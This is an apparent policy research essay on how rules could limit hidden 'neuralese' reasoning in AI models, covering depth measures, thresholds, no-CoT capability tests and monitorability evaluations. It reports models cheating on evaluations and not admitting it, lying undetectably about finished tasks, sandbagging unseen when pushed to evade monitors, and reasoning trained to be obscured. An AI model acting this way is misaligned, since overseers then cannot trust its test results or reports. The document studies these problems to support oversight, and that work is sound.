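The measure can't replace depth. An ordinary model already does an enormous amount of parallel work when it reads a full context, so Redwood expects its total to be similar to that of a single model that reasons in vectors. But if models that already reason in vectors switched from exchanging text to exchanging vectors, the measure would register the change, while depth might not. Redwood warns that this switch may be very easy once such models exist. Even if companies can't avoid building these models, Redwood would still like companies to avoid connecting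 them this way.

A fixed limit on opaque computation would soon cause problems, because the total grows in proportion to the computation each model does, which developers increase much faster than depth. Redwood wants the measure mainly to catch very large jumps. A rule could catch them by expressing the total as a multiple of one full-context pass through the same model. An ordinary agent would then score about 1 whatever the model's size, and the pooled agents would score at least 1,024.

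### Should very slow loops be exempt?

Redwood's main definition counts every opaque loop, including those that take a step only once a day or once a week. Redwood calls counting these slow loops "wholly sensible", but offers an alternative definition that exempts them for anyone who wants to target only fast reasoning.

The exemption has some merit. At one step a week, the 50 cycles would take almost a year, and overseers could study the memory between steps. Without an exemption, an agent could also break a depth limit merely by staying in service. If the limit were ten times the reference model's depth, an agent that updated an opaque memory every night would exceed it on the eleventh night, even though it had become no better at hidden reasoning within any one day. The exemption would also remove an inconsistency in Redwood's definition, under which a nightly update to stored activations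 counts but a nightly update to the weights does not always count.

The argument against it is that some dangers depend more on persistence than on speed. An agent that kept a hidden aim, or a record of what each monitor had missed, would need few steps to do harm over several months. A single step can also carry a lot of information if the memory is large.

The exemption would also be easy to abuse if it applied to each agent separately. Suppose 1,000 agents share a memory and each updates it once a week, at staggered times, so that each update builds on the last. Every agent meets the limit of one step a week, but the memory goes through 1,000 steps in that week. The rule would have to limit how often the memory changes, whichever agent changes it.

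Developers need the exemption less than the example of the eleventh night suggests, because they can delete the stored activations every few days and rebuild them from the agent's written records, which brings the depth back down. If an agent can't resume its work from those records, it depends on something in its memory that nobody has read.

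## Would testing a model's abilities draw a better line than inspecting its architecture?

One test of ability is to delete an agent's stored activations and see whether it can carry on from its written records. Unlike a depth calculation, this test can show that the agent does not need its hidden memory. Some researchers would base the whole rule on tests like this one, ignoring a model's design and measuring what it can do with reasoning that nobody can read.

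A rule based on testing abilities would treat a looped transformer and a much larger ordinary transformer the same way if they were equally capable without a chain of thought. To cover both halves of the safety argument that Schulz proposed, it would need to test what a model can do without a chain of thought and how reliably a monitor catches what the model does with one.

### How long a task can a model do in its head?

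*Think Fast* (Gould et al., 2026) measures no-CoT capability, which is what a model can do when it must answer without writing a chain of thought. It expresses this capability as a time horizon, the time a person would need to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

A follow-up post from the same team, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, describes the tests. In 31 benchmarks, the model must answer with a single token. Another six require longer output, such as a piece of code. The questions cover mathematics, science, puzzles, programming and spotting sabotage by other models. The researchers correct the scores for lucky guesses, give every benchmark equal weight, and fit a curve of this form:

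chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^s)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and s sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers repeat the fit thousands of times on random resamples of the benchmarks and questions.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an estimated horizon of 3.0 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from about 50 seconds to 62 minutes. Using data from 2019 to April 2026, Gould and colleagues forecast that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

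### GPT-6 Astra and the trouble with easy tests

The team ran the suite on GPT-6 Astra on 7 September 2026. Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks and scored an average of 19.5 percentage points higher across all 37. The table shows both models' accuracy on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Chains of lookups | 63% | 100% |
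| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder abstract puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Predicting the results of code tests | 54% | 98% |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

Many of the largest gains came on tasks that need several steps in a row. In the lookup task, each answer determines where the model must look next, and Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups without an error.

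These scores are easier to interpret than the horizon. Astra got at least 98% on ten benchmarks, and a benchmark that a model passes at every task length cannot show where its ability runs out. The researchers fitted the curve to the 31 single-token benchmarks and got a horizon of 2.5 hours and a steepness of only 0.28. A curve that flat implies that, without writing anything down, Astra would solve more than a fifth of tasks that take a person 250 hours, which is hard to believe.

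To get a more plausible figure, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on them. The horizon fell to 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. Leaving out the benchmarks Astra had saturated gave 9 minutes, which they thought was probably too low. They settled on a range of 8 minutes to an hour, with 15 to 40 minutes most likely. They noted that the UK AI Security Institute had estimated 30 minutes from mathematics alone, though some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data.

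A commenter on the post asked what evidence supported the zeros. The researchers replied that Astra did badly on some much shorter tasks, such as Sudoku, and that adding just three hypothetical benchmarks with very long tasks would lower the estimate to about an hour. This is a fair reason to expect Astra to fail a 96-hour task, but a weaker one for a two-hour task, because its estimated horizon was 2.6 hours on a benchmark about spotting sabotage from a record of actions. The lower end of the range therefore looks safer than the upper end.

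Even 8 minutes would exceed the forecast's figure for 2028. But a halt could hardly be based on an estimate that drops from 2.5 hours to 19 minutes when researchers add hypothetical tests. A regulator would have to keep adding longer tasks before models could solve the current ones.

The run also shows that a depth limit can miss a jump in ability. If OpenAI's statement about Astra's depth is correct, the model is at most twice as deep as GPT-4, so a limit of twice GPT-4's depth would allow it. An ability test measures the jump whether it came from loops, training or size.

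The same applies to filler tokens, which leave depth unchanged. Including the numbers from 1 to 500 in the prompt raised Astra's score on competition maths by about 12 percentage points, but including the numbers from 1 to 10 lowered its score on questions about strategic scheming by about 14 points. No-CoT capability depends on how the tester prompts the model, and the prompt that draws out the most ability varies by task.

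### A no-CoT test still needs a definition of "readable"

The test is simple with an ordinary model. The researchers told Astra to give the answer as its first token and checked that it had produced no reasoning tokens beforehand.

With a model like COCONUT, the tester must decide what "without a chain of thought" means, because the model might go through 1,000 continuous thoughts before its first word. If the tester switches them off, the test measures only what the layers can do in one pass and misses the ability the rule is meant to limit. If the tester allows them, they must also decide whether to allow invented tokens, blended tokens, the drafts of a diffusion model and a memory of stored activations.

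The test should therefore forbid readable reasoning and let the model use as many hidden steps as improve its answers. Officials would not need to calculate the model's opaque serial depth, but they would still need to decide which outputs count as readable, which is harder.

A test that includes a monitor comes closer to avoiding the problem, because if the monitor detects the behaviour, it matters less whether the model's intermediate steps were words.

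### OpenAI's tests of monitorability

*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, tests how well one model can predict another's behaviour from what the second model writes and does. Its suite of 13 evaluations contains three kinds of test.

- In an intervention test, researchers change the prompt, for example by adding a hint about the right answer. The monitor has to detect when the hint influenced the model.
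- In a process test, the model solves a problem in mathematics or physics for which experts have listed every known solution. The monitor has to find one of those solutions in the model's reasoning.
- In an outcome-property test, the result itself reveals what the model did. If the model "passes" the tests for an impossible programming task, for instance, it must have cheated, and the monitor has to notice.

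The score is the share of true cases the monitor flags, multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly clears. A monitor that flags 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.72. Random guessing scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores 0. Unlike some common measures of accuracy, the score doesn't depend on how often a model misbehaves, so it allows fair comparisons between models.

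Intervention tests need an adjustment because testers can't observe which answers a hint caused. Suppose a model picks the hinted option 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must account for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or about 71% of the hinted answers. A monitor that flags at least that share of the hinted answers gets the maximum sensitivity score.

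This measure is lenient when lucky guesses are common. In Guan and colleagues' example, the model follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise. A monitor could miss a quarter of the answers that the hint caused and still get a perfect score. They recommend tasks that a model rarely gets right by chance, and a rule that used this measure would have to require such tasks.

The finding most relevant to latent reasoning is that monitors reading only the chain of thought did much better than monitors seeing only the model's actions and final answers. Guan and colleagues suggest using the latter's performance as a baseline for how well monitoring would still work if developers lost the chain of thought entirely, as with a model that reasons in neuralese.

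In OpenAI's tests, longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. The company's summary, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), adds that a smaller model that reasons for longer can often match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, though it loses a little ability and uses more computation for each answer. Since an operator can change how long a model reasons, a rule would have to require a test at every setting in use, much as it would for a loop count.

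Reinforcement learning did little overall damage in the two large training runs the researchers examined. They caution that two runs are not much evidence and that training at a larger scale might do more harm.

Guan and colleagues also tested whether the suite could detect a model that had been deliberately trained to obscure its reasoning. When they rewarded a model for making its chain of thought uninformative in general, the scores dropped sharply. When they penalised it only for mentioning three topics, the scores dropped in just one of the 13 evaluations. The researchers suspect that those topics seldom came up in training. They conclude that a suite has to be broad, but the result also shows that a suite could miss a narrow loss of monitorability in an area it does not cover.

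These tests could be less informative for better-behaved models. The researchers can measure whether a monitor catches a behaviour only if the model engages in it often enough, and they dropped evaluations from some comparisons because a model did not do so. OpenAI suggests that tests on harmless behaviour could help in such cases, but says it is an open question how well they predict real failures.

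A behaviour may also need no reasoning. In an environment where the tools fail and the model can simply claim that it finished the task, Guan and colleagues found lies that left no trace for the monitor. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own evaluations and found that every model it tested tried to cheat, often without reasoning about it in the chain of thought. The models did not reliably admit it when asked.

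Nine months after the suite appeared, OpenAI reported a clear drop in monitorability. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's finding of "significantly lower full-context monitorability" in Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. "Full-context" means the monitor reads the model's actions as well as its reasoning. Testing can therefore reveal a loss of monitorability before anyone agrees on its cause, which is useful when the architecture is secret.

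### Testing what a model could hide

Most of OpenAI's suite measures what models reveal when they haven't been asked to hide anything. In the post that opened the discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, proposes testing what models could hide if they tried. Under his proposal, a developer could use a model internally only if it fails at serious sabotage while being monitored.

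Each test would combine an ordinary task, a hidden harmful task, and a monitor about as capable as the model. Researchers already have collections of such tests, including SHADE-Arena and LinuxBench. Hubinger would use them to test capability, so a model that would never choose sabotage could still fail if it were able to carry it out unnoticed.

Hubinger chose this measure because it matches the argument that developers already use. Their risk reports rely on the claim that current models cannot carry out sophisticated sabotage without auditors or monitors catching it. That claim depends largely on models needing to write out the details. He thinks neuralese matters almost entirely because it might make such sabotage easier to hide. People who think neuralese is harmless mostly expect interpretability methods to keep up with it, and he says they should be able to show this in the tests.

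Because the monitor may use the developer's own interpretability techniques, whether a model passes depends partly on how good those techniques are. A developer with good enough tools for reading vectors could pass with a model that reasons in them, while another developer could fail with an ordinary transformer. One participant in the discussion pointed out that this makes the proposal resemble a general cap on ability. Models do more unspoken reasoning as they grow, even if their developers take great care with the chain of thought, so developers would eventually need better monitoring before they could use a stronger model.

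The proposal targets the danger more directly than a depth limit does, but it would not show whether a model reasons latently. It could also halt a model that doesn't reason latently, if that model is skilled at sabotage and its monitor is weak.

### The case for deciding before training

A respondent in the same discussion, whose name is missing from GreaterWrong's copy of the thread, called the proposal reasonable and better than no commitment, but preferred to add a ban on training neuralese models.

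The respondent worried mainly that the argument would begin after the developer had paid for training. The staff would dispute whether the tests drew out too much ability or resembled real use closely enough. The respondent also expected companies to choose something cheaper than another training run, such as a little extra training to repair monitorability, and then argue over whether the repair had worked.

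The respondent also argued that sabotage tests cover only a few behaviours that researchers already know to look for. A readable chain of thought can reveal things that nobody thought to test. A model could therefore do well in every test and still have lost much of what makes its reasoning useful to overseers. OpenAI's experiment with three forbidden topics supports this, since 12 of the 13 evaluations showed no clear effect. The respondent mentioned but did not develop an argument that neuralese may make scheming more likely, which a test of ability would not address.

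Hubinger answered that clear evidence of harm makes a design easier to withdraw. Without it, people who want the design withdrawn are asking a company to give up better performance because of a suspicion.

The respondent doubted that the evidence would come in time, because a new architecture might at first change how fast hidden ability grows but not its level.

An example with invented figures shows how this could happen. Suppose the no-CoT horizon of ordinary models is 3 minutes and doubles every year, while that of a new architecture also starts there but doubles every six months. After six months, the horizons are about 4 and 6 minutes. The published interval for GPT-5.5 runs from under a minute to more than an hour, so current tests could not reliably distinguish the two horizons. After two years, the horizons are 12 and 48 minutes, and by then the company has built several generations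 of models on the new design.

Astra does not settle which of them is right about the evidence. Its no-CoT scores jumped within one generation, which is the kind of visible change Hubinger is counting on. But outsiders cannot tell how much of the jump came from the architecture rather than training or size, so evidence that a model is harder to monitor does not necessarily show which part to remove from the next one.

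The release fits the respondent's prediction better, since OpenAI went ahead despite the fall in monitorability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company's concerns came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions. Those may be good reasons, but a company can always offer reasons like them for a finished model, and no commitment obliged OpenAI to stop.

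A company can nonetheless use tests to hold back a model internally. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations that can block internal use, followed by a period of restricted access, and says that OpenAI paused work that did not meet its new safeguards. Although these evaluations concern alignment and Hubinger's would measure whether a model could succeed at sabotage, OpenAI already runs them at the point where he would run his.

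### Elicitation and sandbagging

A test shows how a model performed on one occasion, which may be below the full ability that the rule needs to cover. Elicitation means drawing out that full ability, for example through better prompts or extra training. Sandbagging is when a model deliberately performs worse than it can.

Ability tests make a model look safer than it is if testers elicit too little of its ability or the model holds back. A depth calculation errs the other way, since it can make a harmless model look too deep. Those errors are more acceptable in a rule meant to prevent a dangerous mistake.

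Hubinger considers elicitation the trickiest part of his proposal. For now, he would train the model directly on completing the sabotage tasks without alerting the monitor, and he expects current models would still fail. He thinks this would be too harsh in the long run, because a capable model given enough practice against one monitor might beat it without posing much danger in ordinary use. He would prefer to base the amount of training on how much pressure to evade monitors the model would realistically face during its development. A developer, or even an honest regulator, could easily underestimate that pressure.

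Redwood Research would report results at several levels, from lowest to highest: a simple instruction, a carefully chosen prompt, fine-tuning on the hidden task, and possibly heavy training. Redwood considers some training necessary because a model might otherwise fail on purpose. Reporting a range of results would be more honest than reporting a single pass or fail, but a stopping rule would still have to specify which level counts.

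OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag, or deliberately underperform in evaluations, without detection when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors. That doesn't show that Astra sandbags unprompted, but it does make a low score from such a model weak evidence that the model lacks an ability. Watching its chain of thought during the test would not rule out sandbagging.

In a separate post, Redwood Research made a similar criticism of the risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. The report presented experiments to show that the model was not capable enough to evade monitoring. According to the post, the model may often have recognised the tests as tests, and the testers may not have drawn out its full ability. The author thought the report could have offered calibrated guesses about the model's covert abilities, based on other evidence, instead of relying on weak experiments. Such guesses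 may be a company's best available information, but a regulator would struggle to defend a halt based on them if a developer challenged it.

A model cannot change its depth figure by deliberately underperforming, because the figure is calculated from its code. The developer can still manipulate the figure by leaving out a feedback channel or submitting a configuration it does not deploy.

### Using both

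The table shows how each approach would handle some difficult cases. It assumes that the no-CoT test lets a model use its hidden steps.

| Case | Depth limit | No-CoT test | Sabotage test with a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary transformer becomes much more able without growing much deeper | Allows | May halt | May halt, unless monitoring improves too |
| The chain of thought turns into garbled text | Allows, by Redwood's definition | Allows | Halts if the monitor can no longer catch sabotage |
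| A model has a very deep architecture but makes little use of it yet | Halts | Allows | Allows |
| A deep model reasons in vectors that the developer can read well | Halts | May halt | Allows |
| A shallow but dangerous model underperforms on purpose | Allows | Wrongly allows | Wrongly allows |

Adding a depth limit can reduce the damage if the tests fail, because a shallow model that has fooled the testers still has to write out its longest reasoning. The limit does not make the tests trustworthy, as the last row shows.

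A rule could combine a depth limit with tests of ability. If it halted development only when a model exceeded the limit and also failed the tests, a deep model could avoid the halt by sandbagging, and an ordinary model that had become dangerous would avoid it by staying within the depth limit. If either failure were enough, the rule would cover more cases but also stop more harmless models. The respondent to Hubinger wanted both kinds of commitment partly because a ban on neuralese architectures would remove some of the hardest arguments about test results. Developers would have fewer finished models with unfamiliar designs and doubtful monitorability to argue about.

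Officials could also apply the two checks at different times, using the depth limit to review a plan before the expensive training run and the ability tests to check the finished model before anyone in the company uses it. The tests would catch what officials cannot predict from the plan, such as garbled reasoning or a sudden gain in what the model can do without writing out its reasoning.

Testing could begin earlier than Hubinger's proposal requires. Redwood Research wants companies to report on promising research prototypes once the prototypes approach frontier ability, and points out that an architecture is easier to abandon early in its development. It suggests measuring how much a new method raises no-CoT capability relative to overall capability. It would measure both with a score that combines results from many benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

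Suppose that a 10-point gain in the overall score has usually come with an 8-point gain in the no-CoT score. If a new architecture added 10 points overall and 16 without a chain of thought, it would have increased hidden reasoning by more than general progress explains. This comparison allows for the fact that every better model does more reasoning without a chain of thought, and it would count against the architecture even if the prototype were too weak to do any harm. It doesn't measure absolute danger, so a very capable model that followed the old trend would pass, and a rule would need the sabotage tests to assess that model.

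Redwood also proposes that companies say in advance what evidence would show that a deep architecture does not reduce monitorability. A stopping rule could use such evidence to grant exemptions. A developer would build a prototype, let testers fine-tune it to hide its reasoning, and ask permission to scale up the design only if monitors still caught it doing so. The exemption should lapse if the final model had more loops, larger hidden vectors or much more reinforcement learning than the prototype, since each could give it hidden abilities that the prototype lacked.

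## Where should the threshold be set?

Officials can start from the depths of models already in use. Redwood Research calculated NLS depth for a range of open models and found that none of those that reason in a written chain of thought exceeded 17,000. It has no figures for closed models, but would be surprised if any had more than twice that depth. The 60-layer reference model has a depth of 5,160, well below the highest open model. If it used 1,000 continuous thoughts, its depth would be 5.16 million, about 300 times that of the highest open model.

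Almost any limit in that gap would separate ordinary models from those that reason in vectors for hundreds of steps. Models that use only a few loops or continuous thoughts are harder to classify, because a large ordinary transformer could reach the same depth.

### How fast ordinary models get deeper

Across open models, Redwood finds that a model's depth in layers grows roughly as the fourth root of its active parameters, the ones it uses for each token. A model with 16 times as many active parameters is therefore about twice as deep. The two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, fit this pattern. The larger has 3.8 times as many active parameters as the smaller (49 billion against 13 billion), so it should have about 1.39 times as many layers. It has 1.42 times as many (61 against 43).

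Redwood turns the pattern into a projection in three steps:

- Training compute for frontier models grows 5 times a year, a figure from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of statistics kept by a research organisation.
- The Chinchilla scaling laws, a well-known guide to spending a training budget, advise developers to increase active parameters and training data in proportion. Active parameters then grow as the square root of compute.
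- Depth grows as the fourth root of active parameters, and so as the eighth root of compute.

The eighth root of 5 is about 1.22, so depth would grow 22% a year and double in three to four years.

The first assumption could be somewhat wrong without changing the result much. Epoch AI's 90% interval for compute growth is a factor of 4 to 6 per year, which means depth would double every 3.1 to 4.0 years. Growth may also slow. Epoch AI expects frontier training runs to reach about nine months around 2027, beyond which longer runs may not be worthwhile. Training time has been growing by a factor of about 1.4 per year. If that growth stopped and nothing replaced it, depth would double in about 4.4 years.

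The second assumption matters more. DeepSeek trained its two models on almost the same amount of text, 33 and 32 trillion tokens, so nearly all the extra compute for the larger model went into making it bigger. If the whole industry spent its extra compute that way, depth would grow as the fourth root of compute, or about 50% a year, and double in under two years. Redwood also thinks developers may find it best to scale depth somewhat faster than the projection assumes.

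However, open models have hardly become deeper in recent years, because developers have improved them partly by having them write longer chains of thought. The 22% is therefore more an allowance for future growth than a measured rate. It also rests on the assumption that developers will keep using ordinary transformers.

### Four forms of threshold

A fixed number is the simplest threshold. Developers would know the limit years in advance, and nobody would have to agree on what counts as a comparable model. But with growth of 22% a year, successors to the reference model would reach 17,000 in about six years without any loops or latent reasoning, and officials would then have to raise the limit or halt ordinary development. A fixed number also only makes sense if the method of calculation is fixed.

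A limit set as a multiple of a named open model's depth depends less on how depth is calculated, at least for similar designs. Gemma 3 27B has a depth of 5,332 by the approximate formula, so a limit of twice that would be 10,664. The choice of model needs care, since twice the depth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would be at least 24,400, largely because a trivial calculation inflates its figure.

A limit on yearly growth compares a developer's deepest model with the deepest it had a year earlier. It is useful when nobody knows what depth is safe, because it detects sudden increases from any starting depth. GPT-6 Astra may be an example of such an increase. OpenAI's chief scientist compared its depth with GPT-4's, but Redwood thinks the models just before Astra may have been no deeper than GPT-4, or somewhat shallower. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessor and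 still be within a factor of two of GPT-4. However, the limit gives the most room to whoever already has the deepest model, and a new company has no earlier model to compare.

The remaining form bans any system whose opaque depth grows in proportion to the steps it takes. An ordinary transformer's depth grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. For continuous thoughts, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a formula in which the number of steps, C, multiplies everything else:

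O(L × C × (log T + log D))

Here L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens and D the width. Officials could check for such growth by doubling the number of steps. Doubling the length of the reference model's text barely changes its depth, but doubling its continuous thoughts from 1,000 to 2,000 raises the depth from 5.16 million to 10.32 million.

This ban needs no numerical limit, and errors in calculating depth hardly affect it. If a calculator overstates every depth by 28%, the calculated depth still doubles when the true depth does. The ban needs to define a step, and the definition should include anything a system can repeat a variable number of times while it runs, such as thoughts, updates to an opaque memory, or loops that the operator can add. A developer could try to evade the ban by fixing the number of thoughts at 1,000 and calling the depth constant.

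The table applies one version of each rule to the reference model. It assumes that the loop counts are fixed, each loop has its own cache, and the model can vary its number of thoughts. For the growth limit, it also assumes that the developer's deepest model a year earlier had 50 layers of the same width, which gives a depth of 4,300. Growth of 25% would allow a depth of 5,375.

| Reference model | Depth | Fixed limit of 17,000 | Twice Gemma 3 27B (10,664) | Growth of 25% a year (5,375) | Ban on proportional growth |
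|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 5,160 | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Looped 2 times | 10,320 | Allows | Allows | Forbids | Allows |
| Looped 16 times | 82,560 | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Allows |
| With 1,000 continuous thoughts | 5,160,000 | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |

All four rules stop the model with continuous thoughts and differ only in how they treat loops. The growth limit is the strictest, but it would also stop a developer who moved from 50 ordinary layers to 63. The ban on proportional growth is too lenient on its own, since it would allow 16 loops, which give the reference model the depth of a 960-layer transformer, nearly five times the highest figure for any open model. For very short hidden chains, however, the ban is stricter than the fixed limit, which would allow three continuous thoughts, with a depth of 15,480.

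The ban and a numerical limit therefore work better together. The ban covers systems that can extend their hidden reasoning as long as a task requires, and the limit covers systems with a large but fixed depth, including the one with exactly 1,000 thoughts.

### A false alarm: DeepSeek-V4-Pro

DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes its reasoning in ordinary tokens and has no opaque loop from one token to the next, but its NLS depth is unusually high because it repeats a small calculation in every layer.

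An ordinary transformer keeps one running vector for each token, and every layer adds its result to that vector. DeepSeek-V4-Pro keeps four. As it adds each new result, it also mixes the four vectors using a 4 × 4 table of weights. Training is more stable if every row and column of the table adds up to 1, so the model divides each column by its sum and then each row by its sum. Dividing the rows changes the column sums, so the model repeats both steps 20 times.

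Redwood counts the 20 rounds as a depth of 100. The model runs them twice in each of its 61 layers, for a total depth of 100 × 2 × 61 = 12,200. The rounds work on only 16 numbers at a time and have no learned parameters, so Redwood concludes that they clearly can't do dangerous reasoning.

Redwood calls the 12,200 the dominant term in the model's depth, yet says that without these calculations the deepest remaining path is only 25% shorter. The two statements seem to conflict, but *DeepSeek-V4* gives the formula that reconciles them. In words, it is:

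new vectors = B × old vectors + C × layer(A × old vectors)

Here B is the 4 × 4 table, and A and C are weights that carry information into and out of the layer. The model computes B from the old vectors, not from the layer's result, so the two calculations can run in parallel. Each path through the circuit goes through one calculation or the other, and depth is the length of the longest path, which goes through the repeated normalisation. If we leave the normalisation out, the longest path goes through the layers, which are also deep.

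Suppose, for illustration, that the route through the table takes 120 gates, 100 of them for the normalisation, that the route through the layer takes 90, and that each path through the model takes one of these two routes 122 times. The longest path is then 122 × 120 = 14,640 gates. Without the normalisation, the table route takes only 20 gates, so the longest path goes through the layer each time and is 122 × 90 = 10,980 gates, or 25% shorter.

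Subtracting 12,200 from the total would therefore be a mistake. The published figures put the model's full depth between 12,200 and 17,000, so the remaining path must be between 9,150 and 12,750 deep, whereas subtraction would leave at most 4,800. The remaining path is still deeper than the roughly 5,400 that the approximate formula gives for an ordinary transformer of the same dimensions. Some of the difference probably comes from the model's more elaborate attention and from having to compute A before each layer can start.

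This false alarm would matter to a halt only if the limit fell between the two figures. The fixed limit of 17,000 would allow the model either way. A limit of twice the depth of Gemma 3 27B would forbid it, and might still forbid it after officials excluded the normalisation. The ban on proportional growth would allow it, because writing more tokens does not add rounds to the longest path.

### Can the definition exclude such calculations?

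Redwood's most immediate remedy is to exclude them case by case. A company would disclose how much computation the repeated step uses and how many learned parameters it has, which reveals little about the rest of the design. This suits a voluntary report, where the worst outcome is an awkward explanation. Under a stopping rule, each exclusion would let a developer proceed with a training run that would otherwise be halted, so officials would need written criteria in advance.

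The absence of learned parameters is not enough as a criterion. A computer's processor has none, but it can run any program it receives. A developer could build a fixed interpreter into a model and have the learned layers send it long programs as vectors, so the criteria would also have to limit the size of the input. DeepSeek's 16 numbers hold 512 bits, which leaves very little room for a program.

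Another remedy is to measure depth with wider gates. If each gate took in two values of 256 bits instead of 32, all 16 numbers would fit into one gate, and the 20 rounds would add a depth of only 1. But Redwood's definition builds the model's weights into the gates, so a wide gate could also hide a small trained network. To prevent that, Redwood would have to treat the weights as inputs, and officials would then need to recalculate every published depth and adjust their limit. The remedy would also fail for larger tables, since an 8 × 8 table holds 2,048 bits and would need gates four times as wide.

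Redwood also suggests weighting each path by the amount of computation on it, but has not worked out a formula. The idea is attractive because, in DeepSeek's case, the calculation that accounts for most of the depth is just over a millionth of the computation. One round takes about 56 additions and divisions, so 20 rounds in 122 places take about 137,000 operations per token. A model with 49 billion active parameters does roughly 98 billion operations per token, counting one multiplication and one addition for each parameter.

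Weighting is risky because it would also discount small networks that run many times. A developer could add a trained loop with a few million parameters and run it for thousands of steps using only a small share of the computation. Nobody knows how small a network can be and still do useful planning, so a weighted measure would need a minimum weight for anything with learned parameters.

A developer can also change the design. *mHC-lite* (Yang and Gao, 2026) constructs the table directly, as a weighted average of the 24 tables that have a single 1 in every row and column. Each of these has the right sums, so the average does too, without any repetition. On the largest of the three model sizes tested, prediction error was the same as with DeepSeek's method on one set of text and slightly lower on another. Yang and Gao also found that 20 rounds could leave column sums wrong by as much as 100%.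 Their research models were not on the scale of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and with eight vectors the method would have to average 40,320 tables instead of 24. Still, this false alarm looks easy to avoid if the developer hears about it before training.

Future cases may be less clear. Redwood offers a weak reason for optimism: developers carelessly loop calculations that need little compute, but they have an incentive to run those that need a lot in parallel. It also notes that these errors are small compared with the changes that worry it most. DeepSeek's normalisation makes the model look about a third deeper, while 1,000 continuous thoughts multiply depth by 1,000.

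### Increases that add up

Any numerical limit allows increases below it. Under a fixed limit of 17,000, a developer could raise the reference model from 5,160 to just below the limit over several releases, more than tripling its capacity for hidden reasoning. If officials consider that increase too large, they should set a lower limit.

Moving baselines are a more serious problem. Suppose a rule allows twice the depth of the deepest open model at the time. One developer releases an open model at the limit, which doubles the limit for everyone, and another does the same a year later. After five such releases, the limit has risen 32-fold without any violation. The rule should therefore name one specific model as its permanent baseline.

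A limit on yearly growth is designed to let the baseline rise each year. Growth of 25% a year doubles depth in just over three years and increases it more than ninefold in ten. The rule compares each model with the deepest model of a year earlier. If it compared each model with the one before it, a company that released four models a year could multiply its depth by 2.4 in that time.

Small changes can also compound within one system. A second loop, three latent steps before an answer and an opaque memory updated once a week might each look minor to the team that adds it, but their effects multiply if they lie on the same path. Two loops and three latent steps take the reference model to 30,960. Officials have to measure the complete system as deployed, and again whenever a developer adds something.

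### Report, review, halt

A graded response attaches milder consequences to smaller increases. The regular reports that Redwood Research wants from companies resemble the mildest stage, but Redwood has not proposed the stages below that would restrict development. With illustrative numbers, a full scheme might work like this:

- **Report:** Every developer of large general-purpose models reports the greatest depth its systems reach in use and the greatest they could usefully reach.
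- **Review:** Officials examine a design before training if it would be more than 25% deeper than the developer's deepest model a year earlier, or more than twice as deep as a named model that never changes.
- **Halt:** Training may not begin, or must stop, if the depth exceeds the fixed limit or grows in proportion to the steps taken.

A developer that starts with the reference model and increases its depth by 24% a year never sets off the yearly trigger. After six years the depth is about 18,800, above the fixed limit of 17,000, and no review has taken place. If Gemma 3 27B is the named model, a review takes place in the fourth year, when the depth reaches about 12,200. A graded response therefore deals with gradual increases only if one of the triggers has a fixed starting point.

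Reviewers would also need the power to refuse, because if they could only comment, a developer could go through one review after another and keep adding depth. They would need grounds for refusing, which might include a prototype's poor results in tests of monitorability or of ability without a chain of thought.

The review stage is also the right place to deal with false alarms. DeepSeek could explain its normalisation to reviewers, or replace it, while the design was still easy to change. A rule with only one stage would either halt the model at once or need a limit so high that it no longer caught a model with two or three loops.

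The scheme also gives developers an incentive to stay well below the limit. A company that wanted to avoid reviews would keep the depth of its models nearly constant and improve them by other means, such as adding experts or using longer chains of thought. Open developers have mostly done this even without such a rule.

### What evidence links a given depth to danger?

Redwood's case for treating depth as a warning sign starts from the argument that a model has to write out in its text any plan too long for its layers to hold. Redwood's examples of tasks that seem to need such plans are starting an unauthorised deployment inside an AI company, performing well in training to gain power later, and plotting to disempower humanity.

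Redwood gives two more reasons to expect trouble from deeper models. They may learn to reason in less human ways, following several threads at once, which would make their internal states harder to interpret. They could also more easily stop writing down bad intentions, because they would no longer need the text to work them out. Ordinary training already puts some pressure on models to leave such intentions out of the text, for example when developers change a model after a monitor flags its reasoning.

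The argument suggests that more depth is worse, but doesn't identify a depth at which the danger begins. Redwood claims only that depth is a decent proxy for hidden reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) is more cautious, calling it "plausible" that monitorability depends on models needing a chain of thought for long reasoning, particularly on hard problems.

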